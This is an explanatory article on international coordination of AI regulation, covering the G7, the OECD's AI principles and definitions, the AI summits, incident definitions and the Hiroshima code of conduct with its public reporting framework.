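# International coordination of AI rules: the G7, the OECD, the AI summits and the problem of regulatory interoperability

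## The forums, the developers they address, and what interoperability means

International coordination of AI rules is governments' effort to keep their separate rules on artificial intelligence from differing too much. The Group of Seven (G7) opened a discussion of AI principles in 2016. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental text on such principles. A series of AI summits began in Britain in 2023. None of these forums can pass a law. Over the same years, the EU, China, South Korea and several US states passed AI laws that differ in whom they cover, what they require and when. A company that trains a large language model and sells it worldwide has to deal with all of them.

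### The G7, the OECD and the AI summits

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. It works by consensus and has no treaty or permanent secretariat, as Global Affairs Canada explains in *Canada and the G7*. The French Foreign Ministry says in *France's action in the G7* (2026) that the group has "no legal existence". The presidency passes each year from one member state to the next, but the EU does not take a turn. The presiding government chooses the priorities, hosts the meetings, pays for the work and decides which outsiders to invite.

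The focus of G7 work on AI therefore changes with the presidency. Japan used its 2023 presidency to start the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers. Under Canada's presidency in 2025, the leaders' AI statement dealt mainly with getting businesses, especially small ones, to use AI. France holds the presidency in 2026 and the United States in 2027.

The lack of a secretariat also has practical effects. The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October 2026, and the chair's statement called for a coordinated and convergent approach to sharing information about the risks of the most capable models. According to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* by the Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026), the statement names four existing G7 channels: one for digital policy, one for national cybersecurity agencies, one for the cyber experts of finance ministries and central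 banks, and one under the foreign ministries. Ministers discussed a high-level group to connect these channels and left it as an option. A month earlier, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had talked to foreign counterparts about a new AI safety organisation, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

The OECD is a more conventional institution, with a founding treaty, 38 member states and a permanent staff. Its governing Council can adopt decisions, which bind the members, or recommendations, which do not. A recommendation is a political commitment, and the OECD expects those who adhere to it to do their best to carry it out. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for everyone who builds or uses AI and five recommendations to governments.

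States outside the organisation can also adhere. According to an OECD (2024) report to its Council, eight had done so by December 2023: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. China and India had not, although both belong to the G20, whose leaders welcomed principles in June 2019 that were drawn from the OECD text.

The OECD monitors through periodic reviews and does not inspect governments or companies. The committee responsible for digital policy had to report to the Council after five years and must now do so regularly. Its 2024 report found that adherents were implementing the recommendation and that the text remained relevant but needed updating. The Council updated it that May. The same committee had proposed the recommendation, so its favourable view is not strong evidence of the text's quality.

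The AI summits have less structure than the G7 or the OECD. They have no charter and no members, and each host sets the guest list and the agenda. The changing names roughly reflect what the hosts wanted: the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Governments decide at each summit whether to sign the closing text, and signing at one summit creates no duty to the next host.

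| | G7 | OECD | AI summits |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Member; presides in 2027 | Member | Takes part |
| EU | Takes part, never presides | Takes part in the work; not a member | Takes part |
| United Kingdom | Member | Member | Takes part; host in 2023 |
| Japan | Member; presided in 2023 | Member | Takes part |
| China | Outside | Not a member; had not adhered to the AI recommendation by December 2023 | Takes part |
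| India | Frequent guest, in 2026 at the June summit and at one session of the digital ministers' October meeting | Not a member; had not adhered to the AI recommendation by December 2023 | Takes part; host in 2026 |

China and India take part as equals only at the AI summits. India attends the G7 only when invited, and the host decides which sessions a guest may join. At the October 2026 meeting, India joined the session on protecting minors online but not the G7's discussion of AI security with the OECD.

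Governments also form new groups when the existing ones do not suit them. On 9 November 2026 Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society organisations. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating the most capable models and managing their risks. Canada and France were the only G7 states among the first signatories, though others can still sign.

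### The models and their developers

Much of this activity now concerns a small number of companies. The Associated Press reported in *G7 summit focuses on contentious future of AI and US dominance* (2026) that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were on the list for the AI session of the G7 leaders' summit at Évian in June 2026. Their companies develop general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other firms can build into many products. American writers often use "foundation model" to mean much the same thing.

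EU law has a more exact definition. According to *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the research organisation RAND, a model qualifies if it competently performs a wide variety of distinct tasks. As a guide, the law treats a model as general enough if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, a method in which the correct answers used in training come from the data itself. The duties apply to any company that develops such a model and offers it in the EU, wherever the company is based. A developer in California can avoid them by staying out of the European market, but RAND's researchers thought the large firms were unlikely to do so for long.

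A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023. It is still a general-purpose model, but it is no longer at the frontier because newer models are more capable.

It is hard to base a law on a ranking that changes every few months, so several laws set a threshold for training compute instead. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), and developers can calculate it before anyone has tested what the model can do. However, compute is only a proxy for capability, and capability is only a rough guide to danger, so the EU lets the European Commission put a model in the stricter class even when its compute is below the threshold. Governments have also set different thresholds, and those of the EU and the United States at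 first differed by a factor of ten. If the EU's threshold stays fixed, GPT-4, which the Commission counted as above it, will remain above it however much more capable newer models become.

The texts from the three forums are voluntary declarations, codes or commitments. No court or regulator can enforce them directly, though a legislature may copy a voluntary code into a statute, which a regulator can then enforce. Firm wording does not make a text binding. Signatories of the November 2026 declaration commit themselves to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but national authorities set or recognise those standards, so the commitment adds little where an authority has set none.

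### Four degrees of alignment

In *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a study for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Howell and Ifayemi note that "interoperability" is not a term of art and use it for a spectrum of relationships between sets of rules. At one end, two sets of rules are identical; at the other, they contradict each other, so nobody can obey both. Most real cases lie in between, where a company can comply with both but has to do much of the work twice. The cooperative part of the spectrum can usefully be divided into four degrees, which an invented example can illustrate.

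Suppose a developer has tested whether its new model would help someone build a biological weapon. It writes a report for the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models, and then gives the same report to a regulator in Seoul.

If the EU and South Korea share only a vocabulary, Korean officials can understand the report because "model", "serious incident" and "red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) mean the same in both places. But Korean rules might still require entirely different tests, and the developer would then have to start again.

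Under interoperability, jurisdictions have different rules, but a developer can reuse the work it did under one set of rules when it has to meet another. The developer submits its European results in South Korea, runs one extra test that only South Korea requires, and rearranges the document to fit the Korean form. Officials in Seoul then read it and reach their own judgement.

Under recognition, South Korea would accept the AI Office's finding of compliance in place of its own, even though the two sets of rules may not match. If the AI Office did the same for Korean findings, the recognition would be mutual. This requires more trust than the arrangements described so far, because South Korea would have to rely on the competence of foreign officials and the quality of tests it did not supervise. Howell and Ifayemi expected that government AI safety institutes might recognise each other's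 evaluations "at a later stage".

Harmonisation makes the rules the same, so a developer can give both regulators one report in one format. But each regulator can still do its own checks. South Korea could adopt the European rule word for word and still insist on its own examination of the model, so the developer would face two inspections under one rule. A company that needs to move quickly may benefit more from recognition between different systems, where one regulator accepts the other's checks, than from identical rules without recognition.

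Interoperability can also work better in one direction than in the other, as Smith and colleagues showed in a 2024 example. The EU's law required developers of the most capable models to carry out tests, while a US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report the results of only those safety tests they had run. A company that had tested its model to comply with the EU law would therefore have had results to report to the US government, but one that had done only what the US order required might have had none to report to the EU. One option RAND's researchers offered was for the United States to require a copy of whatever American companies reported to the EU. The Trump administration replaced the US policy in 2025, so the question soon no longer arose in that form.

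People want interoperability for different reasons, and the reasons can conflict. Developers want to save work. Howell and Ifayemi care more about whether auditors, researchers and regulators can compare models across borders, and they warn against settling on the lowest common denominator. The warning is fair, because two governments' rules can be highly interoperable while requiring very little of developers.

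### How interoperability became the aim

G7 digital ministers adopted interoperability as a goal for AI rules at a meeting in Takasaki, Japan, on 29 and 30 April 2023. It had been the focus of the G7 working group's talks on AI, according to slides on the website of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN discussion body. The ministers endorsed an "Action Plan for promoting global interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI". In their declaration, "tools" covers regulation as well as technical standards and methods of checking AI systems.

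In the plan, which is about a page long, the G7 ministers resolve to encourage the development and use of international technical standards and to help more people take part in writing them. They "endeavor" to hold a workshop on risk assessment, auditing and "potential certification schemes". They welcome work with the OECD and UNESCO on ways of measuring trustworthy AI, and they hope to persuade developing and emerging economies to accept the OECD principles. The plan has no deadlines. It mentions certification only as a topic for discussion, and no country promised to accept another's tests or certificates.

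G7 leaders adopted the plan at their Hiroshima summit on 20 May 2023, as Digital Policy Alert records in *Adopted G7 declaration including Action Plan for promoting global interoperability*. G7 ministers repeated the aim in March 2024. Two months later the OECD revised its recommendation, partly to stress that governments should work together on "interoperable governance and policy environments", citing the growing number of national AI policies. In May 2026 the G7 digital ministers, meeting in Paris, wrote of "coherence" between approaches to AI risk and "comparability" of risk frameworks, which are less demanding aims than interoperability.

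In 2023 the G7 ministers gave brief reasons for not writing a single rulebook. They shared the goal of trustworthy AI, but said that the policy instruments for reaching it "may vary across G7 members" and that rules should suit the setting in which people use AI, including local institutions and culture. They did not estimate what different rules would cost or what common ones would save.

Circumstances probably mattered as much as principle. By April 2023 the EU was well into negotiating a binding AI law, the British government had just proposed to leave AI to its existing regulators, and the United States had no comprehensive federal statute. A common rulebook would have required at least one of them to change its approach, and any member of the forum can block agreement. The ministers could also draw on the approach they took to cross-border data in the same declaration. Their laws on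 data had long differed, and they promised to build on what those laws had in common to "foster future interoperability".

Many specialists outside government accept the choice. Howell and Ifayemi think identical regulation is an unreasonable goal, because some differences between countries are legitimate. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability*, compare the task to shipping, where common standards let goods move between countries whose road rules differ. The comparison makes the task look somewhat easier than it is. Anyone can measure a shipping container, but there is no consensus on how to manage AI risks, and Howell and Ifayemi count this among the main obstacles to compatible rules.

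## How the OECD's principles and definitions enter national law

Governments that disagree about how to manage AI risks can still agree on terms, and several have taken theirs from the OECD's 2019 recommendation. The recommendation grew out of the work of an informal group of more than 50 experts from government, industry, universities, trade unions and civil society, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019.

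### Ten principles and two revisions

The five principles apply to everyone with a stake in AI, and especially to "AI actors", by which the OECD means people and organisations with an active part in a system's life, from design to retirement. They should:

- pursue benefits for people and the planet;
- respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy;
- tell people when they are dealing with AI, and give those it harms enough information to challenge the result;
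- keep systems robust, secure and safe;
- answer for how their systems work, which includes keeping traceable records and managing risk at every stage.

The five recommendations to governments are to invest in AI research, support the data and computing infrastructure that AI needs, shape a suitable policy environment, prepare workers, and cooperate internationally, including on technical standards.

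The OECD's wording leaves much open and gives developers no test or numerical threshold. Developers should provide "meaningful information", but what counts as meaningful depends on the context and the state of the art. They need to explain a system's data and logic only "where feasible and useful".

The OECD has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it changed only the definition of an AI system. In May 2024 it revised most of the rest, adding references to misinformation, deliberate and accidental misuse, and environmental sustainability. It also called for mechanisms that let people override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

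The most important change for coordination is in the third recommendation to governments, which the OECD retitled from "Shaping an enabling policy environment for AI" to "Shaping an enabling interoperable governance and policy environment for AI". The new text asks governments to cooperate on this across borders, but only "as appropriate". The OECD did not define "interoperable", and a government could probably meet the recommendation on cooperation by attending meetings.

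### One definition in several laws

Lawmakers have copied the definition of an "AI system" more closely than anything else in the recommendation. In 2019 the OECD defined it as a machine-based system that can, for "human-defined objectives", make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. In 2023 the OECD rewrote almost every clause and explained the edits on its website.

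When the OECD revised its definition of an AI system, it dropped "human-defined" from the description of objectives and wrote that they may be explicit or implicit. For example, engineers can program a self-driving car to obey traffic rules without programming in the aim of protecting lives, and a chatbot acquires its objectives partly through training. The OECD also added that a system infers from its input how to generate outputs. It added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that the definition covers generative AI, although it regards content as technically a subset of the other outputs. It replaced "real" with "physical" because virtual environments are real too. Finally, it added that some systems adapt after deployment, and it reworded the remark that systems operate with varying levels of autonomy, which could suggest a single system whose autonomy changes over time.

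The OECD also wanted its definition to line up with work in Japan and the EU, which was still negotiating its AI Act, because this would strengthen the OECD's own position. The OECD was adjusting its text with the EU's law in view, so the EU did not simply adopt a finished international text.

EU legislators wanted the same alignment, and wrote in Recital 12 of the EU AI Act's preamble that the definition of AI should closely follow the work of international organisations to help "international convergence and wide acceptance". The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. Its drafters took their definition from the OECD's 2023 revision, citing the quality of the OECD's work and the need to harmonise terms across countries (Council of Europe, 2024).

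American legislators have borrowed from both versions of the OECD's definition of an AI system. Congress used the 2019 wording almost unchanged in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 follow the revised wording.

| Element | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention | Colorado, 2024 | California, 2025 |
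|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Machine-based system | Same | Same | Same | "Engineered or machine-based" system |
| Objectives | Explicit or implicit | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Inference from input | Yes | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Same | Same | Same four, reordered | No examples |
| Effect on physical or virtual environments | "Can influence" | Same | "May influence" | "Can influence" | "Can influence" |
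| Autonomy | A remark that systems vary | Part of the defining sentence | A remark, as in the OECD text | Dropped | Part of the defining sentence |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | A remark that systems vary | Optional: "may exhibit" | A remark, as in the OECD text | Dropped | Dropped |

The EU made the most consequential changes to the OECD definition. It moved autonomy, which the OECD only remarks on, into the defining sentence and so made it a condition. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system with no autonomy is not an AI system. This condition excludes few systems, because it rules out only those that work entirely under manual control. A program that needs a person to type in the input still meets it if the program produces the output by itself. Adaptiveness is not a condition, because a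 system "may" have it but does not have to.

The preamble and the Commission's reading of it narrow the definition much further. EU legislators wanted to exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, and the Commission built a longer list of exclusions on that idea. It excludes a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions by fixed rules, and a forecast that uses last week's average temperature as tomorrow's. It even excludes some machine learning, such as a model that predicts network traffic to allocate a satellite's bandwidth, reasoning that such a model only makes an established kind of optimisation more efficient.

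Read plainly, the OECD's definition covers the satellite model, because the model infers predictions from its input and those predictions affect a physical network. The Commission's reading is also hard to apply consistently. Its guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something AI, yet they exclude the chess program, which works by search. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

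In Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI Systems"*, the law firm Linklaters complained that the Commission's guidelines leave "plenty of grey" but doubted that this makes much practical difference. The Act's main duties fall on a narrow set of uses, and the technology in those uses will often clearly be AI. Credit scoring looks like an exception. The Act treats it as a high-risk use, but some lenders score borrowers with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that the Commission names among the excluded methods. A bank that uses it could therefore have a serious argument that the high-risk rules do not apply, although the exclusion appears in a passage about optimisation and may not extend to lenders.

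The Council of Europe's text stays closest to the OECD's definition. The legal commentary *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes it with "may influence" where the OECD has "can influence", a difference that seems unlikely to change which systems are covered. More importantly, the drafters allow countries to specify the definition further in their own law but not to limit its scope. The EU ratified the convention in May 2026 and declared that it would apply it to companies through the AI Act. If the courts accept the Commission's exclusions, the EU will apply the convention with a narrower definition than the convention's own. The conflict is probably small, since the convention concerns systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and a bandwidth optimiser rarely could. It is also not yet pressing, because in October 2026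 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, no ratification other than the EU's, and no date of entry into force.

Colorado's definition has no autonomy condition, so a company there could not avoid the law by arguing that people control its software at every step. California's definition refers to a system "that varies in its level of autonomy". Read literally, that is the misreading the OECD had tried to prevent. The error should matter little, because California's duties depend on whether a model was trained with more than a set amount of computation, and any model above that threshold will meet any definition of AI.

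Another weakness of copying the OECD's definition is that each legislature has to adopt updates separately. The OECD updated its definition in 2023, but Congress's statute kept the 2019 wording, which refers to "human-defined objectives" and doesn't mention content. The statute probably still covers chatbots, if the OECD is right that content is a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. But two laws that copy the OECD at different times can end up with different definitions.

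### Incidents

The OECD has tried to do the same for things that go wrong. In the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), it proposed definitions meant to work across borders while leaving each jurisdiction to decide which incidents it wants to address. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

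- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so.

The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is structured like the OECD's definition of an incident but sets a higher threshold. Harm to health must be serious, and disruption of infrastructure must be serious and irreversible. If a company's faulty AI controller cut a town's electricity for an hour and nobody was hurt, the OECD would count this as an incident. Under the EU's definition, the company could argue that the disruption was reversible and that it had nothing to report. If an engineer had noticed the fault in time, the OECD would call it a hazard,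 a category the EU's definition lacks.

The OECD also designed a reporting form, because a common definition of an incident does not by itself give regulators comparable records. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) started from four existing schemes: the OECD's classification of AI systems, its portal for product recalls, its AI incidents monitor and an independent incident database. The four schemes contained 88 criteria for describing a system, a product or an incident. The team kept the ten that appeared in at least three schemes and added 19 that it judged necessary to fill gaps.

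Only seven of the resulting 29 fields are mandatory: the title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the system and the name of its developer are optional. That makes sense for a form that anyone can fill in, including a bystander who does not know which model was involved. But a regulator who wanted to find out whether one model had caused problems in several countries would need those optional fields. Perset and colleagues suggest that authorities could make more fields mandatory. They intend the form to complement national schemes, not replace them.

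The clearest sign of official use comes from the EU. In draft guidance on reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems, the European Commission (2025) wrote that the EU's monitoring "seeks to align with the OECD framework wherever possible". The Commission published its own reporting template with the draft, so it has not adopted the OECD's form. Personal links may help alignment, since the co-chairs of the OECD's expert group on incidents included a Commission official and staff of two American bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the US AI Safety Institute.

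Perset and colleagues argue that countries should agree on a form for incident reporting before they set up their schemes, because changing the schemes afterwards would be "costly and inefficient". They don't estimate the cost, but their reasoning is sound. Countries have little time to agree, because legislatures have begun writing incident reporting into law.

### How the OECD tracks what governments do

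The OECD follows up mainly through a twice-yearly survey, which asks a contact person in each participating government to report new AI policies, with their budgets and target groups. It puts the answers into a public database. In its report to ministers, the OECD (2024) counted 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions as of January 2024. Of these, 850 came from the EU and the 46 countries that had adhered to the recommendation. Forty-one of the 46 had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. The OECD now says the database covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations.

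The OECD took this "wealth of policy initiatives" as proof that countries were committed to the principles, but it is weak proof because governments report on themselves and the recommendation is so broad that a research grant or a training course for workers counts as carrying it out. Many of these governments would have paid for AI research even if the OECD had written nothing about it.

Better evidence comes from cases where officials used the OECD's work by name. According to the OECD's report, Japan referred to the principles in major government initiatives, and NIST used the OECD's classification of AI systems in its guide to managing AI risks. Italy, Lithuania, South Korea and Türkiye told the OECD that they had drawn on the principles in their national strategies. These cases show that officials read the text and found it useful, but not that any country adopted a rule it would otherwise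 have rejected.

Since then the OECD has created an index of countries' progress, with the stated aim of providing a single measurement framework for trustworthy AI. Unlike a list of policies, an index allows comparison between countries, and a low score might embarrass a government into acting. But the index's designers also have to turn phrases such as "as appropriate" into numbers, and their choice of indicators will in effect decide what counts as following the recommendation.

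The third part of the follow-up is the Global Partnership on AI, once a separate initiative. The site menu above the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a post of 4 December 2026, describes it as a partnership integrated with OECD members' own work on AI and advised by experts from around the world. (Its abbreviation, GPAI, is also the usual abbreviation for general-purpose AI in EU law, which is unrelated.) The partnership also approved the incident reporting form in December 2024.

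Companies are involved mainly through the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD runs. The OECD digital policy committee's next formal report on the recommendation is due by May 2029, and later reports may be up to ten years apart.

### The same words, different duties

Suppose a company sells software that uses machine learning to rank job applicants. The software is an AI system under every definition in the table. In the EU it is also a high-risk system, so the company will have to meet detailed requirements once those rules apply. Colorado's act of 2024 required developers of such tools to take reasonable care against discrimination. California's act of 2025 imposes no duties on the company unless it also trains frontier models. Congress's act of 2020 organises federal research and places no duties on private developers. The definition brings the software within the subject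 matter of most of these laws, but the company's duties depend almost entirely on their other provisions.

The European Commission likewise writes that the "vast majority" of AI systems face no requirements under the AI Act, even if they meet its definition.

The OECD's principles are compatible with very different kinds of regulation. The OECD counts both the EU's AI Act and the United Kingdom's cross-sectoral principles as examples of its influence, although the first is a binding statute with fines and the second is guidance for existing regulators. If both implement the OECD's principles, those principles give a government no basis for choosing between them. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) compared more than 40 laws, standards and guidelines, including rules from the EU, US states, China, Japan and South Korea. It found overlapping controls as well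 as requirements that only one jurisdiction imposed. The United States, Japan and South Korea are OECD members and the EU takes part in the organisation's work, but China is not a member.

Defenders of the OECD's approach reply that vocabulary has to come first. The OECD argues that governments cannot legislate on AI without defining it, and that their rules can work together across borders if they all use the same definition. The drafters of the Council of Europe's convention also hoped that common terms would help countries apply several international texts coherently. But the OECD does not expect common terms to be enough. Newman (2024) reported in *EU's AI Act serves as global model, OECD official says* that a senior OECD official thought the EU's Act would influence other countries, but that large economies' different approaches still made interoperability necessary.

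The case for shared definitions is strongest for incidents. If one country counts near misses and another counts only deaths and serious injuries, nobody can add their figures together or see whether a problem is spreading. The case is weaker for tests and compliance documents. A Korean official can use a European test report without a shared statutory definition if they know what the European terms mean. Common vocabulary makes this easier and reduces mistakes, but a good translation would often be enough.

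The shared vocabulary also lacks the terms that matter most to developers of general-purpose models. The recommendation defines five terms (AI system, AI system lifecycle, AI actors, AI knowledge and stakeholders), but not "general-purpose model" or "frontier model". The EU regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter of the AI Act, and the Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system leave out the difference between models and systems. Each legislature has therefore had to define for itself the terms that determine whether a company such as OpenAI or Mistral AI has special duties.

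## The G7 Hiroshima code of conduct and its public reporting system

The G7 addressed the developers of advanced models directly. Its leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 30 October 2023 they published its two main results, a set of guiding principles and the more detailed International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems, usually called the Hiroshima code. That December the G7's digital ministers combined both texts in a "Comprehensive Policy Framework", which the leaders endorsed.

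The negotiators finished the code in just over five months, while the EU took about three years to finish its AI Act. The code's voluntary status probably helped, because no G7 government had to change its laws to accept it.

### Eleven actions for developers

The code consists of 11 actions, which the OECD later reprinted one by one in its *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024).

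Two of the code's actions concern dangerous capabilities and misuse. Developers should identify, evaluate and reduce the risks of their systems before and during deployment, using independent testers as well as their own. After release, they should keep watching for vulnerabilities and patterns of misuse. The G7 lists risks that deserve attention, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves or train other models, and threats to democratic values and human rights.

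Three of the code's actions are about disclosure. Developers should publish what their systems can and cannot do and which uses are unsuitable. They should share information about incidents with other developers, governments and researchers. They should also disclose their policies for governing AI and managing its risks.

Three more actions concern protection. Developers should secure their models against outside attackers and disloyal staff. They should also, "where technically feasible", give users ways to recognise AI-generated content, such as watermarks. Finally, they should manage the quality of their training data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

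The remaining three are closer to research and investment priorities. The G7 wants developers to study safety and societal risks, to apply advanced AI to problems such as climate change, health and education, and to help write international technical standards.

The G7 code is more specific than the OECD's principles, but it leaves the hard decisions to developers. The G7 tells them not to deploy systems that pose substantial risks to safety, without saying when a risk becomes substantial, which test would reveal it or who should decide. Two companies could test whether the same model helps people make biological weapons, reach opposite conclusions about releasing it, and both comply with the code.

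### How an organisation reports

The code of October 2023 had no mechanism for checking whether organisations followed it. Italy took this up during its 2024 G7 presidency, and in the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024 the digital ministers committed to monitoring how organisations apply the code. The G7 then asked the OECD to design the mechanism, as the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) explains. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations from ten countries between 19 July and 6 September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*. It launched the finished version, the Hiroshima reporting framework, on 7 February 2025.

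Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI can take part if it is based in a member country of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or in a jurisdiction that has adhered to the OECD's AI recommendation. This appears to exclude Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The requirement to work on advanced AI is loose, because the OECD defines "advanced AI systems" in much the same words as AI systems in general. Organisations that have filed reports include the Paris transport operator RATP and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

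The OECD sets out the procedure in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. An organisation fills in an online form and attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff check that the organisation is in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They then publish the whole report under the organisation's name. Participants must report again at least every 12 months, and the OECD may ask them for extra filings or for supporting information that it keeps confidential.

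An organisation that commits to the code and completes the form can appear on the OECD's website under the "HAIP Brand" (HAIP is the Hiroshima AI Process). The OECD stresses that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

The OECD does not check whether the answers are true. It states on the page listing the reports that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them before publication. It can delist an organisation that gave inaccurate information or acted against its own report, but it has no routine for finding such cases and would have to rely on journalists, researchers, competitors or former employees to notice them. Delisting would remove the company's logo from a web page. A false public statement might also violate ordinary consumer or securities law, which is probably a stronger deterrent.

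### The first round, in 2025

The first version of the questionnaire had 39 questions, most of them open-ended, in seven sections. The OECD published 19 reports that spring, and the total reached 25 by the end of the year. *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the organisations that submitted the first 19.

The OECD's analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, appeared in September 2025 and covers 20 of these reports, although later OECD pages imply that it covers all 25. It is mostly descriptive. According to the OECD's summary of the findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, many organisations used red-teaming, and developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms had more advanced evaluations and paid more attention to risks to society as a whole. Most organisations told users when AI was involved,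 but few had adopted technical tools such as watermarks. Companies that sell to consumers published documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts.

Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, highlighted that companies emphasized EU legislation when they described their approach. So some companies were already using a voluntary G7 form to describe work that a binding law had influenced.

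*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, gives a better idea of the reports' quality. It draws on the 24 reports available in late November 2025, a survey of 110 people, and interviews with some of those who had designed or used the framework. The study comes from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two Washington research organisations. Google, Microsoft and Amazon fund Brookings, and one co-author has since joined Amazon's cloud business, but the findings are not especially flattering to large developers.

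The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Eight wrote as developers, six as deployers (organisations that put AI to use), and the rest as both or in some other role. A customer trying to learn which of two companies tested its models more thoroughly would often have had to compare one company's general policy with the other's account of a particular product.

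The answers also lacked detail where it mattered most. Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. This was partly because many questions in the questionnaire took the form "Does your organization do X?", so companies could answer that they had a privacy policy without explaining how they kept personal details out of a model's outputs.

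Bogen and colleagues noticed that some developers of the largest models gave less detail than smaller firms and linked to documents they had already published, even though they faced the most scrutiny and had the most staff to write a full answer. Links save work, but if a company changes or deletes the linked page, nobody can reconstruct what it reported that year.

### Version 2.0

The OECD revised the framework after a trial with organisations from seven countries and launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, the day before a meeting of the G7's digital ministers. The new version changes how the OECD asks its questions but keeps essentially the same seven themes: risk evaluation, security, transparency, governance, labelling AI content, funding research and serving wider human interests.

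| | Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 7 February 2025 | 28 May 2026 |
| Structure | Seven sections, 39 questions | Seven themes |
| Form of answers | Mostly free text | Several questions combine tick-boxes with free text |
| Roles | One set of questions for everyone | Model developers, application developers and deployers can focus on the questions for their role |
| AI agents | Not a distinct focus | Questions about risks and controls specific to agents |
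| Reports | 25 in 2025 | 31 from June to September 2026, and four published in November |

The tick-boxes let readers count practices across organisations. *Inside AI risk management*, a post by OECD staff dated 23 November 2026, presents them as a way to see both how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out.

A second post, *Governing agentic AI* of 1 December, gives such counts for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little human help. Of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September, 26 build or deploy agents. Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 describe how their risk management over a system's lifetime covers agents. Only eight describe assessments that go beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach.

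The most informative figure is the last one, that eight of the 26 organisations reported assessing whole systems. An agent with access to a company's payment system can do harm that the same model could not do in a chat window, so testing the model alone misses much of the danger. Eight is a low number for organisations that volunteered to describe their safety work, and practice among companies that did not take part could well be worse. Some organisations may assess whole systems without having mentioned it, however. One of the eight was a very small firm, so size does not fully explain the gap.

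### Who pledged and who filed

At the launch of version 2.0, the OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to file a report using it. Of the 55 legible names on its list, 20 had reports published by the end of November 2026. About 15 other organisations, including Anthropic, filed without being on the list.

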